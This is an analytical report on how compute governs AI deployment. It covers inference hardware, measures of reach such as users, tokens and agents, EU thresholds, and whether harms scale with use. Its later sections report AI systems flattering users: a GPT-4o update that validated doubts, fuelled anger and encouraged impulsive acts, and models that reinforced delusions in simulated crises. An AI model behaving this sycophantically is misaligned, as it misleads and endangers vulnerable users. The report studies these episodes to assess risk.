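# Deployment scale and the compute needed to serve frontier AI to millions of users

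## The claim that compute gives control over deployment

Compute governance means using computing hardware to influence artificial intelligence. A government might count the specialised chips on its territory, decide who may buy them, or order a data center to stop running a particular program. Most of the debate concerns how companies build AI systems, but a smaller part concerns what happens after they release them. The idea is that serving millions of people takes many chips, so whoever controls the chips can influence whether the service continues.

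*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute gives control over deployment, with two equally important qualifications in footnotes. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. Four of the nineteen, including Heim and Anderljung, wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that suspicion of a bias toward AI developers "is healthy".

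### What happens when someone asks a model a question

A model here is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the stage in which an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake on its examples. When training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone who has that file and enough hardware can run the model.

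Inference is running a trained model to produce answers. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word answer is roughly 400 tokens. Each token requires a large number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, which are performed by AI chips, high-end data-center processors intended for AI work. "Compute" is the usual word for both the capacity of these chips and the amount of calculation they do.

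Chips differ in speed, so a plain count is misleading. The research group Epoch AI instead converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The unit is rough because a chip's usefulness depends on the job.

When a person types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the phone sends the text over the internet to the company's servers, which do almost all the work. Software there picks a group of machines to handle the question. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes the next steps in unusual detail for the company's Claude models. Short and long texts go to different pools of servers, and follow-up questions tend to return to the server that took the first one. Each model is too large for a single chip, so Anthropic splits it across tens of chips or more. Those chips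 calculate a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one, and the calculation repeats with that token added to the text. The servers send the answer back to the phone as a string of tokens.

A company that offers an AI app doesn't have to own the chips it runs on. Anthropic serves Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Users need only a phone and a connection, because the models run in data centers. This makes it plausible that controlling the hardware could give control over deployment.

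### The argument and its two qualifications

Reduced to its steps, the case that Sastry and colleagues make runs as follows.

1. Once a model has left training, its impact on society correlates with how widely people use it.
2. Deployment to millions of users takes a large amount of compute.
3. Society can detect compute, count it, and withhold it from particular actors.
4. So a regulator who identifies and regulates large amounts of compute can significantly influence what AI does to society.

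The step about hardware is the easiest to check, and it holds up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100e (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), roughly seventeen times what it had two years earlier. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, for around a billion users. If the same split applied to the year-end hardware, about 870,000 H100e served those users, or one for every 1,150.

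In their 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues wrote that most AI compute goes to inference, citing figures of 80 to 90% from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. At OpenAI, the share was closer to half in 2025 and lower the year before. The premise that this claim supported still holds, because it requires only that serving be expensive in absolute terms, not that it use more compute than research. But an assessor cannot assume that nearly all of a developer's chips serve the public.

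Sastry and colleagues qualify the claim about impact by noting that it does not rise linearly with use: "some inferences will be significantly more impactful than others." Reach (how widely people use a model, counted in people, messages, tokens or tasks) therefore can't stand in for impact. A million people asking for recipes may have less impact than one person who gets a workable design for a new pathogen. Sastry and colleagues use the pathogen example and point out that such a design could circulate far beyond the place where the model runs. They add that serious risks could come from models that a company uses only internally. In a further footnote, they concede that the link between deployment compute and impact is less clear-cut than that between training compute and capability.

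The correlation still holds for effects that build up across many users. Bengio and colleagues class these separately as systemic risks from widespread deployment, including labour-market disruption and the erosion of human autonomy. Limiting hardware would plausibly limit these effects, but it would do much less about rare, very harmful answers. Such an answer takes no more compute to produce than a harmless one of the same length, so the small size of a deployment is poor evidence that it poses little danger.

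The other qualification concerns who owns the hardware. Sastry and colleagues write that wide deployment takes a lot of compute in total, but not necessarily a lot of centrally owned compute, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, many individuals can download and run the model independently. A million home computers running the same model add up to a large quantity of compute, but nobody can shut them all off. In that case the step about hardware is still true, but the conclusion fails because it also requires that the compute have few enough owners for somebody to act on it, which the numbered steps leave out.

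How much this weakens the argument depends on the size of the model. Sastry and colleagues observe that frontier models, the most capable of their time, are too large to run efficiently at scale on household hardware. Publishing the weights of such a model moves control from one developer to whichever companies have suitable data centers, a real but partial loss of control. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that public weights matter less if models come to use far more compute each time someone runs them. Other trends make public weights matter more. Engineers compress large models into small ones, and the compute needed for any fixed level of ability falls every year. By 2024 a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion already ran on a phone, though slowly. The argument is therefore strongest for the newest and largest models and weakens for each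 generation as it ages.

### Why hardware is easier to govern than software

The claim that society can detect, count and withhold compute rests on four properties that Sastry and colleagues name: compute is detectable, quantifiable and excludable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack these properties, because files can be copied and shared at almost no expense without removing the original.

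AI supercomputers have become easier to detect since they wrote. They described machines that drew up to dozens of megawatts. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest that Epoch AI now tracks, draws 1,037 megawatts. Outsiders can find such sites from satellite images and building permits, and can estimate what is inside them even where the owner publishes little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of one site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e, using satellite imagery, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and what is known about chip supply.

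In September 2026, however, the public tracking in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites. A government could narrow this gap by demanding reports, which a research group cannot do. The harder problem is that finding a building does not reveal which models run in it. Sastry and colleagues note that the owner would have to monitor its customers' work and report on it, which raises privacy concerns. Internet traffic is a less intrusive clue. A cluster that serves users needs constant internet traffic, as Heim and colleagues point out, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site.

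Quantifiability is the simplest of the four. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Nobody can measure a research team's talent that way. The count gives capacity, but working out how many people that capacity can serve takes a separate calculation.

Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects. While one customer uses a chip, another cannot, and whoever possesses it can cut its power or network connection. The developer often doesn't possess the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, according to Epoch AI, and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. At least two parties, the developer and the company that owns the chips, can therefore shut down a service that runs on rented hardware.

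Chip production is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Ownership of the finished chips has become more concentrated since the 2024 paper. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

These two kinds of concentration give different powers. Control over chip-making limits how fast a service can grow, but has little effect on chips already installed. Stopping a running service requires the cooperation of the data center's operator. By Epoch AI's best guess, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. Cutting off one developer would therefore leave most of the world's capacity untouched, and a model with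 public weights could run on some of it.

Although society could use compute to control deployment, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the compute thresholds in existing AI rules apply to training and don't cover inference. It also isn't obvious that a government should have this control in every case. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over compute invites capture by powerful companies and could help a state suppress dissent.

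### One fault in two kinds of model

A centrally served model, such as Claude, runs only on hardware that its developer or the developer's partners control. On August 25, 2025, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, and a small number of people who had asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers. Anthropic rolled the change back on September 2, and users didn't have to install or decide anything.

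If a similarly serious fault is found in the weights of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, after 5,000 hosts have copied them, the developer can publish corrected weights and ask everyone to switch. (A host is a company or person that runs a model on its own or rented hardware.) But each host decides for itself, and some will never hear of the request. Bengio and colleagues write that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released".

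Even central control can involve several companies. In the same weeks, Anthropic fixed a separate fault that had sent requests to the wrong servers. The fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud by September 16, but was still rolling out on Amazon's when Anthropic published its account.

### The questions an assessor must answer

Someone judging a particular deployment can turn the argument into five questions. Their order matters because most of them depend on the answer to the one before.

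1. How far does the model reach? People, messages, tokens and tasks are different counts, and a service can look large on one and modest on another.
2. What does that reach do? The assessor has to separate effects that grow with the number of users from harms that a handful of uses could cause.
3. How much hardware does it take? This turns the tokens that users demand, above all at the busiest hour, into a number of chips.
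4. Does that hardware exist, and can the service get it? Chips that other customers have already rented do not help.
5. Who can switch it off? The candidates are the developer, the owner of the chips, and any government with authority over either. For an open-weight model the assessor has to ask this about every host large enough to matter, and the answer may be that nobody can stop them all.

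## How to measure a model's reach

Measures of reach can grow at very different rates. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users and 6 billion tokens a minute through its API, which lets other companies' software call a model. Early in 2026 it reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 15 billion tokens a minute. The number of users had grown by about an eighth, while API traffic had more than doubled. Which measure to use depends on what the assessor wants to know.

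### Weekly and monthly users

An active user is someone who used a service at least once in a stated period, usually a day, a week or a month. Companies mostly count accounts, so a person with separate work and home accounts may appear twice. User counts are useful for judging how many people a model could affect and how many would notice if it stopped working. They are a poor measure of how much each person uses it, since a student who asked one question and a programmer who worked with the model all week each count once.

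OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the largest recent figure, 1.2 billion weekly users on September 29, 2026. OpenAI calls this a "collective" number, which suggests it covers all the company's products. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), gives the same number for ChatGPT alone.

Google's Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users as of October 28, 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Rijo puts growth since July at about 5%, from 950 million, but that is probably too low. The app had already passed 1 billion by August 11, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), so the October total could be well above 1 billion.

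OpenAI's lead over Google is probably larger than the 20% gap between their reported figures, because OpenAI's figure counts weekly users and Google's counts monthly users. A service always has at least as many monthly users as weekly ones, since someone who opens an app once a month is a monthly user but appears in only one of about four weekly counts. If two-thirds of Gemini's monthly users opened the app in a given week, the comparison would be 1.2 billion against roughly 670 million. The two-thirds is only an illustration, and the true fraction can't be calculated from the monthly figure alone.

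Journalists often repeat a user figure without the period it covers. BNN Bloomberg's headline *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives no period. Alphabet, Google's parent company, included "monthly" in its earnings presentation but left it out of its earnings release, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) left it out too. An assessor who can't find the period should not use the figure in a comparison.

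### Users of a product and users of its strongest model

Companies usually publish the number of people who use a product, but an assessment usually concerns one model, which may have far fewer users. Rijo reports that from October 9, 2026, free Gemini accounts could use only Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models they had been using. Google then released Gemini 4 Argon to consumers on paid plans only, and Alphabet did not publish the number of paying users. Google at first restricted Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest model, to a group of trusted cyber defenders, so in late October Carbon reached a tiny fraction of the billion people who used the Gemini app.

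OpenAI's published figures show that it had just over 50 million subscribers when it had 900 million weekly users. A model reserved for subscribers could then have reached at most about one user in eighteen.

Google's search engine raises a different problem because it shows some people AI output they did not ask for. In AI Overviews, Google's models write summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the feature's monthly users at over 2.5 billion in May 2026. AI Mode, a conversational form of search, had passed 1 billion, and the Gemini app had passed 900 million. An AI Overviews "user" may have typed a question, scrolled past the summary and clicked on a link. The 2.5 billion figure is therefore the right starting point for estimating how many people could see a false statement, but it is far too high as an estimate of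 how many rely on AI. Adding the three figures together would overcount users, since many people use all three services.

These categories may soon be harder to separate. Pichai (2026) said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had merged AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience by July.

### Messages and tokens

A message is one turn in a conversation. Before using a message count, an assessor should check whether it includes the model's replies or only what users send. Unlike user counts, message counts show how often people consult a model. In the year to May 2026, for example, the Gemini app's monthly users rose from 400 million to 900 million while its daily requests grew more than sevenfold, so the average monthly user was making about three times as many requests. But messages vary greatly in length, from a word of thanks to a 100-page contract.

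Token counts capture that difference in length. Input tokens are the text given to the model, including the user's question, the earlier conversation and any attached documents. Output tokens are the text it generates, including working notes that users may never see. Output tokens better measure how much a model produces, but estimating the chips required takes both counts, because processing input and generating output load the hardware differently.

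By Pichai's count, Google's monthly token total rose from 9.7 trillion in May 2024 to roughly 480 trillion a year later and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, or about 105 trillion a day. Google's API was then processing about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day, which would be about a quarter of the total if the total includes API traffic. By October the API was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, more than four times the level of a year earlier.

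Google doesn't separate input from output tokens in these totals, but Epoch AI judges in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that they very likely include both. It converts the May figure to 1.2 billion tokens a second and assumes 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output, which gives about 130 million output tokens a second. At the ratio Epoch AI uses for coding agents, 25,000 to 1,000, the same total would contain about 46 million. Comparing one company's combined total with another's output can therefore be off by a factor of ten or more.

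### From messages to tokens: a worked conversion

OpenAI publishes API tokens but has not given a matching count for ChatGPT, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI did this for September 2025 with a short multiplication:

tokens per day = messages per day × tokens per message × (1 + API use as a share of ChatGPT use)

The message count is an extrapolation. ChatGPT handled 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.627 billion in June 2025, 5.8 times as many. Three more months of growth at that rate would multiply the count by about 1.55, to roughly 4 billion a day. Epoch AI then assumed 4,000 tokens per message, which gives 16 trillion tokens a day, and that API use added a quarter as much again, for a total of 20 trillion.

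The table changes one assumption at a time. Two rows use average token counts per request from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Epoch AI cites these averages as about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens.

| Assumption changed | Tokens per day |
|---|---|
| None | 20 trillion |
| No growth in messages after June 2025 | 13 trillion |
| Message growth slows to a doubling each year | 16 trillion |
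| 800 tokens per message (OpenRouter's average output) | 4 trillion |
| 6,800 tokens per message (OpenRouter's input and output) | 34 trillion |
| No API use | 16 trillion |
| API use of 6 billion tokens a minute, as OpenAI reported | 25 trillion |

Message length affects the result most. Varying it across plausible values changes the result more than eightfold, while varying either of the other two assumptions changes it by less than a factor of two. An assessor who can get only one more number from a company should ask for the average tokens per message, with input and output listed separately.

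That separation also affects what the 20 trillion means. It looks more like a count of input and output together, although Epoch AI describes it as what the model generates. The 4,000 tokens are five times OpenRouter's average output, which would be high for an answer alone unless the model wrote long working notes first. Epoch AI also called its result comparable to Google's 35 trillion tokens a day at the time. If Google's count includes input, as Epoch AI later judged, the comparison works only if the OpenAI estimate includes it too.

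A second check, based on OpenAI's hardware, gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. That range includes 20 trillion, but it is wide enough to include most of the alternatives in the table too.

The estimate is already out of date. OpenAI's API processed 15 billion tokens a minute in early 2026, or 21.6 trillion a day, which is more than the whole estimate for the previous September. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users were each still sending as many messages of the same length, ChatGPT would account for 18 trillion tokens a day. The total would then be near 40 trillion, with API use exceeding ChatGPT use. A new calculation should use OpenAI's own API count instead of the assumed quarter.

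The September 2025 estimate for ChatGPT works out to about 20,000 tokens per day for each of its 800 million weekly users. Heavy users consume far more. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI, or about 23 million per employee per day. A few million people working at this rate would use more tokens than all of ChatGPT's ordinary conversations, while adding very little to a count of users.

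### Tasks, business customers and agents

Completed tasks would be the most informative measure for many purposes, since they come closest to measuring the work done. They are also the hardest to count, because someone has to define a task and check that the model finished it. Google gave a count of this kind in May, when it announced that people had generated more than 50 billion images with its Nano Banana models, but that count doesn't show how many of the images anyone kept.

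Tokens give a rough substitute. In tests cited by Epoch AI, the evaluation group METR found that GPT-5 (OpenAI's main model in September 2025) typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. Twenty trillion tokens a day would cover 20 million to 200 million such tasks if the model did nothing else. Epoch AI also converted tokens into an equivalent number of human workers, with a median of 7 million and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. That interval is too wide to be of much use in assessing a deployment, and the conversion counts tokens spent on failed attempts as work.

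The number of business customers shows how far companies have built a model into their operations. IT之家 reported that 2.5 million businesses were using OpenAI's products in September 2026. A business may be a two-person shop or a bank, so it also helps to count customers by how many tokens they use. As of July 2026, nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than 1 trillion tokens in the past year, and more than 2,000 had each processed over 100 billion. At 4,000 tokens a message, 1 trillion tokens is 250 million messages.

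An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The useful count is how many agents are running at once, because that is how many someone would have to supervise or stop. Companies more often publish how many people use their agent products. ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office work and programming, had over 35 million weekly users in September 2026. Google's Antigravity had more than 2.4 million in July.

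The number of running agents could be far above or far below these figures. Most users have nothing running at a given moment, but one user can start several agents and leave them working. *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, by the Chinese technology blog 赛博禅心 (2026), reported that Codex tasks now continue in the cloud after the user closes the computer, and that OpenAI's new personal agents, called Dots, are always on. If one in ten of the 35 million users had a single agent running, there would be 3.5 million agents. An agent that wrote continuously at 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users accept, would produce 3 million tokens a day, equal to the output of 150 average ChatGPT users in the conversion above. Real agents pause while they wait for tools, so this is an upper limit at that speed.

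### Use outside the developer's own apps

A developer's user count normally covers people who sign in to its own products. A patient who books an appointment through a hospital's chatbot may be using an OpenAI model without being included in OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion users. OpenAI's API token count would include the patient's tokens if the hospital buys from OpenAI directly, but may not if it buys through a partner's cloud platform.

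This gap is likely to grow. 赛博禅心 reported that at its September 2026 event OpenAI announced managed agents on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. OpenAI also announced a way to sign in to 16 partners' products with a ChatGPT account and use the allowance from one's ChatGPT plan there. Such sign-ins could cause the opposite error, since one person might be counted as both a ChatGPT user and a user of the partner's product. The remedy is to list every route by which people reach the model, ask for the number of tokens on each, and add up tokens instead of users.

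For open-weight models, the developer may have only a download count. Google's Gemma models had passed 900 million downloads by July 2026. The number of users could be lower or higher than the download count, because one programmer may download the same model dozens of times and one downloaded copy may serve thousands of people.

### How European law uses reach

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, about a tenth of the population. For a search engine, an active recipient is someone who has submitted a query and seen the results. Providers must publish their count at least every six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

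ChatGPT has legally crossed this threshold. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was now a Very Large Online Search Engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive the designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. OpenAI must meet the additional duties by January 2027, including assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and public security.

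Regulation has lagged well behind ChatGPT's growth in the EU. Search Engine Land reported that ChatGPT's search function had 41.3 million monthly recipients there in the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold. A year later, the count was about 159 million and the Commission was still assessing whether the rules applied, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest count as 185.6 million for the six months to September 30, 2026, more than four times the threshold.

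The figure of 185.6 million covers only people who used ChatGPT to search the web, so an assessor should not quote it as ChatGPT's European reach. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU users. They consider it unsettled whether the chat function will ever be designated separately, but they see a case for treating it as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must already assess.

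The EU's AI Act considers a model's business users as well as its end-users. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Most of these describe the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results, but two concern reach. One is the model's impact on the EU market, which the Commission presumes is high once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no figure.

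The threshold of ten thousand businesses is low for a large developer. OpenAI would reach it if only one in 250 of its 2.5 million business customers were in the EU. But the criterion applies to a single model, and those customers are spread over several. Meeting it also establishes only market impact, which the Commission then weighs with the other criteria. The largest models already exceed the training-compute threshold, so the reach criteria matter most for popular models that fall below it.

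Neither law sets a threshold in tokens or running agents. A search service with 1 million European users, each running dozens of agents all day, would be far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users.

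## How to judge whether impact grows with reach

An assessor who knows how many people use a model still has to work out what all that use does. A simple sum is the place to start:

total impact = number of uses × average effect per use + effects that exist only at scale

The effect of using a model is the difference it made compared with what the person would have done otherwise, such as searching the web or asking a friend. The effect and the count must use the same unit, so a harm rate per message is multiplied by the number of messages, and a rate per weekly user by the number of weekly users. Benefits and harms should be added up separately, because one student's better grades do not cancel another person's injury.

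Doubling the uses of a service doubles the first part of the sum only if the average effect stays the same, and the average often changes because new users want different things. Suppose a harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000 coding conversations and 1 of every 500 conversations about personal life. A service with 90 million coding conversations and 10 million personal ones would have 9,000 + 20,000 = 29,000 cases. Another 10 million personal conversations would raise its reach by 10% and the number of cases by 69%. These rates are invented, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions were substantially more common in personal areas such as relationships than in technical ones.

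The model changes as well. In August 2026 the evaluation group Transluce published tests of 77 model variants on simulated users in mental health crises. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82% of the relevant conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2 to 36%. If a service grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion users while its failure rate fell from 75% to 36%, total failures would drop by 28%, assuming the same share of users in crisis. If the rate fell to 2%, they would drop by 96%. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary use. Still, the gap between old and new models is large enough to outweigh several years of user growth.

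### A rare harm multiplied by a billion users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures for multiplying a small rate by a large number of users. The company estimated the share of users in a given week whose conversations showed possible signs of three kinds of trouble.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People at 800 million users | People at 1.2 billion users |
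|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The 800 million column uses a user count from the same date as the rates. The last column uses OpenAI's user count from September 2026 and assumes the rates have not changed, which nobody outside the company can check. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave a higher user count but no new rates. OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable with the first.

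Adding the rows together could count people more than once, since one person can show several signs. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 to get a yearly one would also overcount, because many of the same people will appear week after week. Rounding alone makes each figure for 800 million users uncertain by about 40,000 people.

Mixing units causes worse errors. *AI in Psychotherapy* applies the rates to 900 million users and correctly gets about 630,000 and 1.3 million people. It then applies OpenAI's 0.01% rate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania to 2.4 billion messages and gets 2.4 million, when the answer is 240,000. It also treats the 2.4 billion as a weekly count, although ChatGPT was handling 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. A week at that pace is about 18 billion messages, and 0.01% of them is 1.8 million. The published 2.4 million is close to that figure only because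 the two mistakes nearly cancel.

False positives are harder to correct. OpenAI acknowledges that a detector sensitive enough to be useful for such rare conversations will flag some harmless ones. Suppose that 0.05% of users showed suicidal planning, and that the detector caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.11% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, nearly three-quarters of them wrongly. OpenAI hasn't published the error rates needed to check how realistic this example is.

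In an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, reported by epocrates, the share counted as mental health use depended almost entirely on how the researchers defined such use. The share was 0.21% when they counted only conversations in which an identifiable real person sought help with a psychological problem.

### Why these counts do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress

People were in distress before chatbots existed, and some of them now tell a chatbot about it. The US government's annual health survey (SAMHSA, 2026) found that 5.3% of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, 1.8% made a plan and 0.9% attempted suicide. If the people who made plans were in that state for an average of 4.3 weeks of the year and all told ChatGPT, the weekly rate would be 1.8% × 4.3 / 52, or 0.15%. This matches OpenAI's figure without assuming any effect from ChatGPT.

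The match is partly luck, because ChatGPT's users are not a representative sample of American adults and many people who plan suicide tell nobody. Still, by this calculation, an assessor might see a rate of about 0.15% if ChatGPT made no difference. That rate is also compatible with ChatGPT helping or harming many of these people.

Correlations with heavy use have a similar weakness. In a month-long study of 981 people, OpenAI and MIT researchers found the worst mental and social outcomes among those who used ChatGPT most (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI. That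 supports the second explanation, that distress comes first, though both could be true.

Medical records give more direct evidence of chatbots' effects. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at one American medical center from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 people, or 0.013%, whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and had apparently set off symptoms in only three previously healthy people. The true number of cases is probably higher, because the search could find a case only if a clinician had recorded the patient's AI use.

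Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures include 0.01% of messages. The percentages are similar by coincidence, so they don't support Bergson and colleagues' claim that their result converges with OpenAI's.

Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* roughly estimates the number of new cases per year at between 1 in 100,000 people on a strict definition and 1 in 10,000 on a loose one. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 12,000 to 120,000 people a year, which is a great deal of harm for one product. Even the higher number is far below the 560,000 people a week in OpenAI's data, but that gap would be expected if most of those people were already ill or the detector had misidentified them.

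A developer could measure the effect much better than outsiders can. When it releases a new version to randomly chosen users first, it can compare signs of crisis among them with those among users who don't have it yet. OpenAI ran this sort of comparison in 2025, but to see which version people liked.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI tested several candidate updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on small groups of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that version felt off because its answers were too flattering and too geared toward keeping people talking, but OpenAI released it.

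OpenAI began rolling out the new version on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version was very sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Users complained at once, and by Sunday OpenAI could see there was a problem. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the sycophancy. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

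OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. That is an upper limit on how many people used the faulty version, since it was fully deployed for only about three days and not every weekly user opened ChatGPT in that time.

OpenAI traced the fault partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tended to favour agreeable answers. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions got more thumbs-up ratings than average.

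This complicates using reach as a measure of impact, because the two factors in the formula are linked. A flattering model can gain users while doing each of them less good. A rise in daily use after an update is therefore weak evidence that the update helped people. An assessor should look for a measure of quality that doesn't depend on whether users liked the answer or came back.

Small tests also miss rare harms because they may include no one affected. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects a fraction p of users, a test needs about 3/p people. That is roughly 4,300 people for a harm that affects 0.07% of users, and 300,000 for one that affects 1 in 100,000. The flattery in this case was common enough for a small test to reveal, but OpenAI's tests before release did not specifically check for it.

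OpenAI quickly withdrew the update, but its chief executive said the March version it restored was sycophantic too. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it available to software developers through the API. By then, OpenAI reported, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that is a share of weekly users, it was around 900,000 people, and some of them were angry enough about losing it that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described a revolt.

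The episode also shows why one adviser with 500 million clients differs from many advisers with a few clients each. Human advisers flatter people too, but they don't all start doing it on the same Friday. If each adviser's error has a typical size σ, and the errors are independent, the average error across N advisers has a typical size of σ/√N. For a million advisers that is a thousandth of σ. If the errors have correlation ρ with each other, it becomes

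σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If the errors of a million advisers have a correlation of ρ = 0.25, the typical error of their average is still about half of σ, the typical error of a single adviser, and adding more advisers barely reduces it. Copies of one model have a correlation much nearer 1, so when everyone consults the same model, society loses the chance for different mistakes to cancel.

### Whether one model makes people more alike

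Sameness exists only at scale, because it describes how similar pieces of writing are to each other. Researchers have tested for it in several writing experiments. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories with no AI ideas, one, or up to five. According to the summary in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), the AI ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more alike.

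Padmakumar and He (2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with a basic language model, and with a version of that model trained on human feedback. This design separates the effect of AI help in general from the effect of the training that makes a chatbot agreeable. Only the feedback-trained model made different writers' essays significantly more alike.

The most informative experiment is a preregistered one by Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors either alone, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI that only helped them explain a metaphor they had already thought of. The researchers converted each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close that list was to the average of the others. A score of 1 means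 the list points in exactly the same direction as that average.

| Writers | Alone | AI supplied ideas | AI only refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

When the AI supplied ideas, the writers' metaphors became more alike, and those of non-native speakers lost nearly all of their extra variety. The metaphors stayed almost as varied as before when the AI only refined the writers' work, though the explanations drifted toward a common style. These shifts are modest, but independent raters gave higher creativity scores to individuals who used the AI's ideas, so each writer has a reason to use them even though this makes the group's work less varied.

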